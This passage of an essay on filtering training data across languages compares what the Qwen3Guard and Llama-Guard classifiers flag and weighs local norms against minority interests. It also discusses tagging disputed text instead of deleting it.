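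Private tools can reflect political sensitivities too. Stranisci and colleagues looked at what the guardrails flagged among English sentences that had passed all four filters. "Politically sensitive" topics accounted for 22.8% of Qwen3Guard's flags, while intellectual property and privacy together accounted for 68.6% of Llama-Guard's. The two tools use different lists of harms, and Meta based Llama-Guard's on its own usage policy. Replacing an American tool with a Chinese one would therefore change which company's concerns shape the result, but might not bring it closer to what users want.

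Following local majorities can instead harm local minorities. Uganda's Anti-Homosexuality Act of 2023 makes promoting homosexuality a crime, and a filter based on majority opinion there might remove health advice written by gay Ugandans. A builder who keeps those pages might be overriding a local norm with an outside judgment, but for the benefit of people whom the norm harms.

Many languages are also spoken in more than one country. Developers of an Arabic or Spanish filter would have to choose among the norms of more than a dozen countries, and migrants may use the language outside all of them. Even a filter that perfectly represented one country's majority would apply that majority's norms to people who live elsewhere.

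Builders could avoid some of these choices by deleting only the agreed minimum and labelling the disputed text. Maini and colleagues already insert a tag before potentially unsafe passages in training, so that the model can later avoid producing text that would call for the tag. In principle, separate tags could record the judgments of different panels, and a newspaper in Nairobi and a school in Seoul could each choose which panel to follow.

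Nobody seems to have tested this approach across countries. It would require paid annotators in every language and leave more abusive text in the corpus. Li and colleagues found that later training could suppress abuse in English, but builders have much less material for that training in most other languages.
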